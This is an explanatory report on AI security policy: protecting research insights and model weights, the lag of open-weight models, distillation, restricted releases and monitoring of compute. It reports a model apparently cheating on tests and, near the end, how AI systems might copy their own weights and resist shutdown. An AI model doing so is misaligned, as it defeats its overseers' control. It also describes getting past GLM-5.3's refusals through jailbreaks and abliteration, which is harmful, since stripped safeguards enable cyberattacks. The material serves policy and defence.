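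| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, travel rules |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with a top state's help | No remote work, staff with security clearances, separate suppliers |

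Compartments divide information so that each employee sees only part of it. A spy hired into one compartment can't collect everything. At level 2 compartments are an informal habit, at level 3 the company's software enforces them, and at level 4 encryption separates them.

Under Level 4, a researcher would work on computers with no internet connection, in a room shielded against radio signals and eavesdropping, and would leave personal devices outside. The researcher could not use AI coding assistants that run on somebody else's servers. Opening the most sensitive files would take two people. The employer would restrict foreign travel, ask about personal relationships, review publications and social media posts, and screen staff as they left the secure area. It would also make everyone take holidays, because irregularities are sometimes discovered when the person responsible is away.

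At level 5, all work on the most sensitive insights would take place at approved secure sites, possibly with living quarters. Nobody could belong to more than one top compartment, which is a problem for AI research because researchers often combine ideas from different areas. The rules would apply even if they prevented staff from fixing a serious breakdown. Building the sites and vetting the staff could take years and might require government help.

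These restrictions would slow down the research they protect. That is a serious problem for a company trying to stay ahead of a rival, and a company that adopted level 5 alone might lose more from slower work than it gained from secrecy. The delay could be an advantage for people who want AI progress to slow down anyway.

The levels are informed judgments that nobody has tested. The RAND team consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately, and asked them to judge which attacks were feasible and which defences would help. The experts disagreed about physical security. Some from cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most from intelligence considered them essential. The team doesn't estimate the damage from losing any particular insight or say which insights deserve protection. Even for level 5, it claims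 only that a system could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

### How secrets end

A company can lose a secret in several ways. It can publish the secret. Employees can take it to a new job or mention it to friends. Spies can steal it. Outsiders can work it out from the company's products. Other researchers can make the same discovery independently.

Security can reduce theft and careless talk, and it can limit what departing employees know. It does nothing about independent rediscovery, which requires no contact with the company. A simple model shows how much this matters. If leaks and rediscoveries happen at random but at steady rates, then

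average life of a secret in years = 1 / (leaks per year + rediscoveries per year)

Suppose that 200 people know a secret, that each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, and that rivals would need two years on average to find it themselves. Leaks then happen at a rate of two a year and rediscovery at a rate of 0.5 a year, so the secret lasts 1/2.5 years on average, or about five months. If only 20 people know the secret, the leak rate falls to 0.2 a year and the average life rises to 1/0.7 years, or about 17 months. Even with no leaks, the average would be only two years. These numbers are invented, and real rates would change over time, but rediscovery always limits how long a secret lasts, and the limit gets shorter as more rivals work on the same problem.

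Rivals also search faster once they know there is something to find. Researchers have many ideas that might work but can test only some of them. When a competitor succeeds, they learn that the goal is within reach and can justify spending more on it. GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, seems to have prompted some rivals already working on large models to move faster. A company that sells a model reveals that its method works, even if it keeps the method secret.

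### How long secrets have lasted in AI

OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months, according to Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They count from November 2023, when the project already existed, to the release in September 2024. Four months after the release, DeepSeek published a paper on its own reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek may have started work on R1 before o1 came out, so the four-month gap doesn't show how much the release helped. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reproduce.

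Buck and Anders also mention a case in which several companies knew the same secret. When DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which show how to balance the size of a model against the amount of training data, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew them. Better security at DeepMind might have kept the knowledge in one company if the others learned of the laws through a leak, but not if they found them independently.

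Buck guesses that working at a leading AI company would tell him about as much as getting all the information he gets now 2.5 months sooner. Staff he asked at AI companies gave similar answers. This isn't an estimate of how long technical secrets last, because Buck was asking about information that helps to make AI safe, and he considers technical advances the least important part of it. He also hears gossip from the many people he knows at these companies, so a small group without such contacts would probably learn things later than he does.

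The history of GPT-3 suggests that developers trying to catch up often already have the insights they need. OpenAI described the model's design and many of its training settings in a public paper, but about two years passed before Meta released OPT-175B, a comparable model whose weights outside researchers could obtain. The biggest obstacle for other developers seems to have been getting enough compute, followed by finding engineers who could make such a large training run work. EleutherAI, a group of mostly part-time volunteers, copied some of GPT-3's settings because it couldn't afford to search for its own. Even with free computing power from a cloud company, it produced only a much smaller model after more than a year of work.

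Published settings probably saved such groups only a modest share of the compute they needed. Published code would have saved EleutherAI more time than Meta, which had more engineers. But we can learn little from this history about how well secrecy works, because OpenAI had already published the main insights. Compute and engineering naturally look like the biggest obstacles when everyone can read those insights.

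Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that leads in AI disappear too quickly to justify giving up safety rules for them. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This shows that followers can catch up fast, but not that they learned the leaders' secrets. They may have found their own methods, trained on the leaders' outputs or bought more chips. Scores also tend to converge as systems approach a test's maximum.

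Secrets could last longer than they do now. Buck and Anders observe that competition pushes companies to release models soon after finishing them. Even when Anthropic held back its Mythos model, it published test results a month after it began using the model internally. But a company whose AI systems sped up its own research might get far enough ahead to stop releasing its best models. Rivals would then have no product to study and might not know what was possible.

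### The Nth Country Experiment

Nuclear weapons provide an older test of how much secrecy can achieve. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) describes how the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out in 1964 to learn whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could design one from unclassified sources. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, began the work, and Robert Selden joined them in 1965. They could ask for calculations and technical support, but only in writing, so that nobody at the laboratory could give them a hint through a facial expression. After about three person-years of work over two and a half years, they had a design that they believed would work without a test.

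It is uncertain whether the bomb would have worked. The National Security Archive (2025), which has published the surviving documents, quotes a State Department notice that calls the design workable. Dobson recalled a senior member of the laboratory telling him that the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, is more sceptical and suspects that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most. Censors removed most of the laboratory's evaluation, but in what remains, the reviewers report that their calculations disagreed with the designers' and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. The experiment suggests that secrecy had not kept the basic principles from a small, skilled team, but it is weak evidence that designing a reliable bomb was easy.

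The three designers compared themselves with the scientists who built the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos. Los Alamos had far more people, including some of the world's best physicists, but the designers had two decades of published research on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics. They also had the advantage of "knowing that a bomb could be built".

The comparison with AI fails for materials, because a better bomb design doesn't make a reactor cheaper. A country with a perfect design still needed plutonium. The Livermore report gives a typical cost of $60 million for a reactor and processing plants, plus about $10 million a year to run them. In AI, insights reduce the amount of compute that a builder needs, so leaks of those insights also weaken the controls on chips.

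The physicists could not test their ideas by exploding a small bomb, but an AI researcher can often try an idea on a small model within hours. This makes it easier to rediscover AI insights and to learn the practical skills that go with them. Frank told officials that even stolen blueprints would convey much less understanding than people imagined. Working software probably conveys more, because the recipient can run it and see what happens. Frank also doubted that any three physicists could have succeeded, since the laboratory's designers were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

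### Public-key cryptography

The physicists at Livermore knew what they were looking for. When GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, made a discovery, outsiders didn't know that there was anything to find.

In the 1960s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages needed to share a secret key beforehand, and armed forces struggled to manage the huge number of keys they used. James Ellis, who worked for the agency, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, including him, thought secure communication impossible without a shared secret or something like it, so nobody looked for a way. Then he came across a wartime Bell Telephone report suggesting that the person receiving a phone call could add noise to the line to drown out the speaker's voice, then subtract the noise to hear the message. The system was impractical, but it showed that secure communication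 without a shared secret was possible. Once Ellis asked himself whether ordinary encryption could do the same, he needed only a few minutes to prove that it could in theory.

Ellis circulated his proof inside the agency in 1970, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods. Williamson's method, the simpler one, shows how small a valuable insight can be. Ellis calls it the sort of idea that is "obvious once some-one else has thought of it". In a toy version, two people openly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. One secretly picks 6, raises 5 to the power of 6, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder, which is 8. The other secretly picks 15 and gets 19 in the same way. They send each other the 8 and the 19. The first person raises 19 to the power of 6, the second raises 8 to the power of 15, and after dividing by 23 both have a remainder of 2, which they can use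 as a key. An eavesdropper sees only 5, 23, 8 and 19, and when the numbers are very large, it is impractical to work out the key from these.

Academics rediscovered all of this within a few years. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography in 1976, about six years after Ellis's proof, and that November they published a method almost identical to Williamson's. Williamson had described his in a secret paper only three months before, though he had thought of it much earlier. In April 1977, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a version of Cocks's method, about three and a half years after he wrote it up. Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, and GCHQ did not reveal it until 1997. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime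 numbers* reports that Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim to parallel invention.

GCHQ apparently kept its secret very well, but its lead still lasted only a few years. AI secrets could last longer, because some improvements show their value only in large training runs, which few organisations can afford, whereas a cryptographer can make a discovery with pencil and paper. They could also last less time, because far more people now compete to improve AI, and companies sell products that reveal what is possible. One case is not enough to show what is typical. If a secret agency made a discovery that nobody has repeated, the public would not know about it.

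Secrecy also had a drawback. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argues that GCHQ had the mathematics but never understood why it was important. Soldiers mostly communicate with people they already have arrangements with, and they can distribute keys through the chain of command. Outsiders were the ones who realized that strangers could use the method to communicate securely, and who invented digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. These ideas now underlie most of the security protocols regularly used on the internet.

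### Secrecy by law

Companies can already sue employees who take trade secrets to a competitor. Trade-secret law covers theft and broken promises of secrecy, but it doesn't stop a competitor from discovering the same thing honestly.

The US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 goes further by letting the government order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publishing the patent application would harm national security. The Act is of little use for AI insights, because officials only review inventions that are submitted for a patent, and companies that want to hide a training method have a good reason not to apply.

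The strictest model comes from nuclear law. Any weapon design information the Livermore physicists produced was "born classified", meaning secret from the moment they created it, even though they worked from public sources. They needed security clearances to work on their own ideas. A similar rule for AI could cover universities and start-ups as well as the leading companies, so it could prevent some domestic researchers from publishing insights they rediscover, which a company's own security can't do.

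The rule would be much harder to apply to AI. Nuclear weapon design is a narrow subject with few civilian uses, whereas the same training method can produce a dangerous model or a harmless translation program. Officials would have to decide which ideas to classify before anyone knew where those ideas would lead. Classifying too little would let dangerous methods out, and classifying too much would make a large part of ordinary computer science illegal to discuss. Researchers in other countries could still publish whatever they found.

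### When publishing helps the defenders

Keeping research secret can also make people less safe, because defenders also learn from published research. AI researchers argued about this in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the release of its full GPT-2 model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then replicated the model and published their version, partly to show that the delay was pointless. Other researchers argued that openness would help people prepare. They borrowed this argument from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell the maker first and the public soon afterwards.

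*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when that argument holds. Publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have had it. It helps defenders if they too would otherwise have lacked the knowledge, a good defence exists, and they can put it in place quickly and cheaply.

Software flaws often meet these conditions. A programmer can fix many flaws within weeks, and an automatic update can send the fix to millions of computers. Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme, since knowing how to enrich uranium doesn't help anyone build a better shelter. Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI is usually harder to defend against than software flaws, because its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People can't easily stop relying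 on familiar voices, and a system that checked every call might be expensive and intrusive. Detection tools can help, but attackers can train systems to evade them.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases. They also reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same result anyway, because if every researcher reasons this way, everything gets published. They suggest that researchers instead ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. This advice is reasonable for a field that can coordinate, but a company that stays silent while its competitors publish may achieve very little.

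A publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use an idea but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and it depends on what researchers release. A scientific idea helps skilled teams, ready-made code helps less skilled ones, and trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model. A developer could therefore publish an idea without the code. Other experts could still use it, but it would be less useful to a small group of amateurs until somebody else wrote the code.

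In the hands of small groups, the most dangerous insights may be techniques that make open-weight models much more capable with little compute. These are also among the hardest to keep secret, because they can be described briefly, many people can test them, and rediscovering them may take hardly any compute. Secrecy probably works better for complicated methods of running very large training jobs, which small groups can't use anyway. It is therefore more promising for slowing a rival company or state than for stopping a terrorist cell.

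Shevlane and Dafoe's calculation leaves out the other benefits of openness, including economic growth, scientific progress and public scrutiny of AI companies. Scrutiny is hard to separate from security. Buck and Anders say that outsiders know very little about how companies train their models to have a particular character, and that the details could affect whether the models are safe. Companies could share such details with a regulator instead of the public. A Californian law already requires them to report to a state office every three months on the risks of models they use internally. But a regulator has fewer experts than the research community, and outsiders can't correct mistakes in reports they never see.

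## Controlling access to trained models

Copying a trained model is the cheapest way to get one, because a copy needs no training and only a few chips to run. The Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The model has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, the parameters take up 320 gigabytes, so they fit on a single server with eight H100 chips, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Those chips cost about $250,000 at the 2025 price. The largest open-weight models are about three times the size of GLM-5.3, and sending one over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes little more than two hours.

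A model can spread when someone steals its weights or the developer publishes them. It can also spread through a paid service, where customers use the model directly or collect its answers to train another one. Developers have some control over these routes until someone else has a copy, and almost none afterwards.

### Guarding the weights

Most discussions of weight security use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. According to a summary with the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of protection. RAND later adapted the scale for algorithmic insights. Level 5 on both scales is meant to stop the most capable states.

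Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights, unlike insights, form a single digital object. A company can therefore protect them by limiting how much data leaves the servers that hold them. If a thief could hide 10 gigabytes a day in ordinary traffic, stealing a model the size of GLM-5.3 would take 32 days, and stealing a one-terabyte model would take 100. A thousand-word answer is about six kilobytes, so a server limited to 10 gigabytes a day could still send more than 1.6 million such answers a day. But a busier service would need a higher limit, and a thief could compress the weights to steal them faster.

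Outsiders can't check how well companies protect their weights. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that laboratories don't publicly state their security levels and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. Level 5 is still a goal, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn it into requirements for data centres. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach it. Nevo also expects AI models to strengthen attackers who have few resources, so security that stops criminals today may not stop them in a few years.

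How much someone gains by stealing a model's weights depends on what everyone else can download. If an open-weight model will match the stolen one in four months, the thief gains a lead of at most four months. A state might value that lead highly. A small group would struggle to get past even moderate security, and it can usually wait for the open-weight model. But a thief who published the weights would give them to everyone at once.

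### How far open-weight models lag

Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and calculated the time since the last date on which no model of any kind was significantly better. This lag averaged four months, compared with three between January 2023 and October 2025.

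The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It used a lenient standard, counting an open model as caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months.

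Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, illustrates the stricter rule. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had come out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on its first day. The lag then grew by a day every day until a better open model came out.

Epoch AI warns that its method may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that private tests may overstate the gap, because people who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside companies, and a poor set-up there can lower the scores.

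Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. In the first part, each model had five attempts at 70 short tasks, with levels ranging from a technical person with little security experience to an expert with ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

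The second part used simulated computer networks. One attack had 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months before it.

AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. In the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new, so DeepSeek's lag on that test was probably more than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. The networks also had no active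 defenders.

Other comparisons give similar figures. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis and finds that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

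| Comparison | Open-weight models | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of many tests | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months | AISI |
| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |
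| Furniture assembly | Open-weight models in general | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

These figures go out of date quickly. GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model for hacking in June 2026. In July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described joint British and American tests of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which NIST reports outperformed GLM-5.2. By September, American government testers considered GLM-5.3 the most capable.

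Most individuals still cannot run a model that needs eight data-centre chips. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. A card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold about 50 billion parameters if the user compresses each to four bits, which leaves some memory for running the model. GLM-5.3 has more than six times as many parameters, so the model that eventually matches it on home computers will be a smaller one. It is unclear whether hacking ability will reach small models as fast as the abilities Epoch AI measured.

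### Safeguards that users can remove

Z.ai took some precautions with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained the model specifically to find security flaws, by letting it practise in controlled environments, but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks and let selected security partners try the model first. The journalists Baptista and Chen add that Z.ai built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks.

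Screening and monitoring programs are separate from a model's weights, so someone who runs the model on a private server can leave them out. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does change the weights, but it doesn't help much either, because AISI finds that people with access to the weights can often easily undo this training.

In a study for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model's safeguards. Simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. The team also edited GLM-5.3's weights to suppress refusals, a technique called abliteration. The original model refused about as often as Anthropic's models, but the edited version refused only 6% of harmful requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model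 has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the edited version could still do most of the model's normal work.

Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers distrust open ones, but other testers also found the safeguards weak. Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen hacking scenarios, and the model refused none, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). AISI says safeguards barely affected its tests of recent open models.

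Nobody has yet found a safeguard that reliably survives modification. AISI thinks several measures together could reduce the risk, but none guarantees safety. A developer could try to keep a model from learning a dangerous ability by leaving the relevant material out of its training data. That might work for a narrow subject that few people have a legitimate reason to study, such as how to make a particular pathogen more infectious. It's less suitable for hacking, because programmers also need to find flaws in order to fix them. Someone with the right data and a small cluster could also add the missing ability with further training.

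A small group could buy or rent a server that runs the edited GLM-5.3 at a useful speed. Tom's Hardware objects that this takes an enormous amount of computing power, which is true for a person at home. Each task also costs little. Kumari reports that a smaller version of the model combined two known flaws into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

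If someone breaks a safeguard on a paid service, the provider can repair it the next day or withdraw the model. After an open release, the developer can do neither, because other people already have copies. Some users choose open models because they can't be withdrawn. In June 2026, the American government decided to block foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the model became unavailable worldwide. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* describes the opening this gave Chinese companies. A business that had already downloaded GLM-5.2 could not lose access to it this way.

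Defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems broke into it. The article quotes a critic who thinks attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

American policy does little about open releases, which nobody can withdraw. The government has repealed its export controls on model weights. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models, which companies can still withdraw, but The Next Web reports that the scheme doesn't yet cover open ones.

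### Learning from a paid service

A customer of a paid service can collect the model's answers and use them to train a weaker model, a process called distillation. If the answers include the reasoning, the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the conclusions.

Distillation needs little compute. Suppose someone collects a million answers of 5,000 tokens each, or five billion tokens in all, and uses them to train a model with 70 billion parameters. By the standard approximation, this takes

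6 × 70 billion × 5 billion = 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP

which 16 H100s could perform in about four days. It is only 2% of the further training that Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow on an existing model, so a training compute threshold would not stop it.

The provider has a better chance of stopping it, but still not a very good one. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, the answers would cost $100,000. If the buyer spread the questions over 10,000 accounts, they would ask only 100 through each, which would look like ordinary use. The provider would have to notice that the accounts shared payment details or were used to ask similar questions. It could also check identities, limit the number of questions and hide the model's reasoning, but these measures make the service worse for honest customers. None of these measures applies to open-weight models, which anyone can question in private.

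Researchers suspect that Z.ai used distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports a suggestion that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which would help explain its rapid progress. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026, less than two months before GLM-5.2, which is long enough for a training run of a few days. Similar answers from the models would not prove the accusation, because the web now contains a lot of text generated with American models, and a developer can pick it up without opening an account.

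It's also hard to say how much ability distillation transfers. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 was worse at hacking than Opus 4.8, so if Z.ai did learn from Opus 4.8, it acquired only part of that ability. How much a weaker model gains also depends on how good it already was and which questions its developer asked the stronger one. A million answers about mathematics would teach it little about breaking into networks. The lag between open and closed models therefore can't show how much longer that lag would be without distillation.

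### Restricted release

A developer can also keep a model from the general public and offer it only to selected users. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The company instead gave trusted defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say the purpose was to give defenders a head start before attackers had similar models, and that the participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic now both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

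A defender and an attacker may both ask a model to find flaws in the same program, and refusals can't separate them because the wording of the request won't show who is asking. A provider that vets its users can help the defender and turn away the attacker. But approving an organisation gives access to everyone there who can log in, and to anyone who steals a login.

Registration also excludes people with good reasons to use the model. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai has made this argument against Anthropic's approach, saying that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers rather than controlled by a limited number of companies. Many open-source developers are volunteers and may have no organisation to register.

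Some people doubt that withholding Mythos protects much. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without it. Aisle, a security company, claims that its own system beats Mythos in several tests, though it has a commercial interest in the claim. The same article reports that OpenAI had just made GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work, more capable and more permissive, and that the model outperformed Anthropic's later Mythos 5 on key tests. One company's restrictions lose much of their value if a competitor offers a similar model on easier terms.

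Withholding Mythos Preview gave a head start about as long as the usual lag of open-weight models. If Z.ai kept to its two-week delay, it released the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, almost five months after Anthropic's announcement. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build complete attacks on part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a harder Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos on 6%.

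Other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up. Barry estimates that it matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Counted from August, that means January or February, before the announcement of Mythos Preview. Irregular's results also point to a longer lag. GLM-5.3 completed three of the thirteen scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but Irregular had seen closed models begin a similar progression in December 2025, with GPT-5.2.

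Some scores may also be inflated because the models remembered code from training. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also used remembered code. The Chrome component in ExploitBench is open source too, so both GLM-5.3 and Mythos may have benefited from having seen its code.

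Restricting Mythos probably did little to slow Z.ai's research. It kept most attackers from using the leading model while they waited for an open one, and it kept outsiders from collecting the model's answers for distillation. Z.ai's own two-week delay was about a tenth as long as that wait. Anthropic could impose the restriction alone, but it could not control when the restriction would end, because that depended on when another developer published a comparable model.

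### Proving that a model is gone

If a developer deletes a dangerous model, other governments have no reliable way to check that every copy is gone. Nuclear inspectors can look for theft by comparing the uranium that enters a plant with the uranium that leaves it, but copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so there is no shortfall to find.

Barnett argues that even tamper-proof records of the whole training process would not rule out a secret copy of the model, because someone might reconstruct the weights from physical signals that the hardware gives off. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outside spy, because the developer has the machines. Inspectors could watch the developer from the day the model's existence became known, but somebody might already have copied it.

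Barnett therefore thinks that if a developer creates such a model, the authorities should at least monitor the developer's inference and keep watching for stolen weights. If the developer had shared the weights with only a few people, the authorities might still be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but they would have great difficulty proving that they had. Deleting a model can still reduce the danger, because it leaves fewer copies to steal, but it can't reassure rivals as much as if nobody had trained the model.

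### Models that copy themselves

So far, a person has had to do the copying. Researchers also worry about autonomous replication and adaptation, in which an AI system obtains computing power, copies its weights to new servers and adapts when people try to shut it down. Barnett notes that a system could do this and spread widely without being able to cause mass harm. If it were also dangerous, stopping it could be extremely hard. He cites a RAND report that considers extreme measures such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions. Even these might fail, because some data centres are shielded.

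The hacking tests provide indirect evidence about one of the skills involved. In Irregular's simulated networks, GLM-5.3 broke into a machine, found routes to others and coordinated work across them. This doesn't show that it could copy itself and keep the copies running. A copy of GLM-5.3 needs hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory, which very few computers have, and the owner of a suitable server would probably notice the extra use. A smaller model could run unnoticed on many more machines but would be less capable.

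Defences that protect a closed model's weights from human thieves also make it harder for the model to run itself elsewhere, because it would have to steal the weights first. An open-weight model with internet access could download its own weights.

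## Watching researchers and small groups

The controls described so far mostly apply to companies, which make the chips, train the models and hold the weights. They do much less to stop a small group that needs only a few chips or already has a copy of a dangerous model. To stop such a group, a government has to watch the people who might belong to it.

### From data centres to homes

Smaller clusters are harder to find, and there can be many more of them. The table shows how many clusters the authorities would have to watch in a country with a million H100s if all the clusters were the same size. The last column follows the judgments of Scher and colleagues.

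| Chips per cluster | Clusters to watch | How hard they are to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | Easy, because of their size and power use |
| 10,000 | 100 | Probably still fairly easy for intelligence services |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Unclear |
| 100 | 10,000 | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 62,500 | Likely to be challenging |

For now, relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, as Barnett notes, so an authority could monitor much of it without monitoring people's homes. But as training takes less compute, the authority would have to monitor smaller clusters. Suppose it starts with every cluster of 10,000 chips or more. To give the same protection, it would have to lower that threshold to 100 chips after 4.2 years if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, or after 2.6 years if it falls sixfold.

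Satellites and power records are little help in finding clusters of 100 chips, so the authorities would have to rely on ordinary police work. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments require owners to report any cluster larger than 16 H100s, search distributors' sales records, interview technicians who build data centres, and investigate suspected concealment. Under their draft treaty, governments would also make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. They chose not to require a formal register of those sales because they expect few chips to be missing once the authorities have catalogued the clusters. That may be optimistic, given how many chips smugglers have already brought into China.

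Scher and colleagues don't want to extend monitoring to consumer computers. They are unsure it could work, and they think it would be morally undesirable even if it did. They would rather restrict research so that building dangerous AI continues to require more computing power than consumer computers have.

### Banning some AI research

The draft treaty would restrict four kinds of research:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
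- methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the compute thresholds
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

Efficient chips are on the list partly because they use less electricity, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide.

An international office would sort this research into "controlled" work, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" work. States could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, and they would have to prevent anyone in their territory from doing it. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities. The office could change the definitions as the technology changed.

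Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for making an exception. Steady progress would eventually let people build dangerous AI on ordinary computers. Sudden advances could do the same with little warning. The Transformer, for example, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress at the average rate. Someone might also find a way to build AI with far fewer chips than present methods need. Barnett also expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

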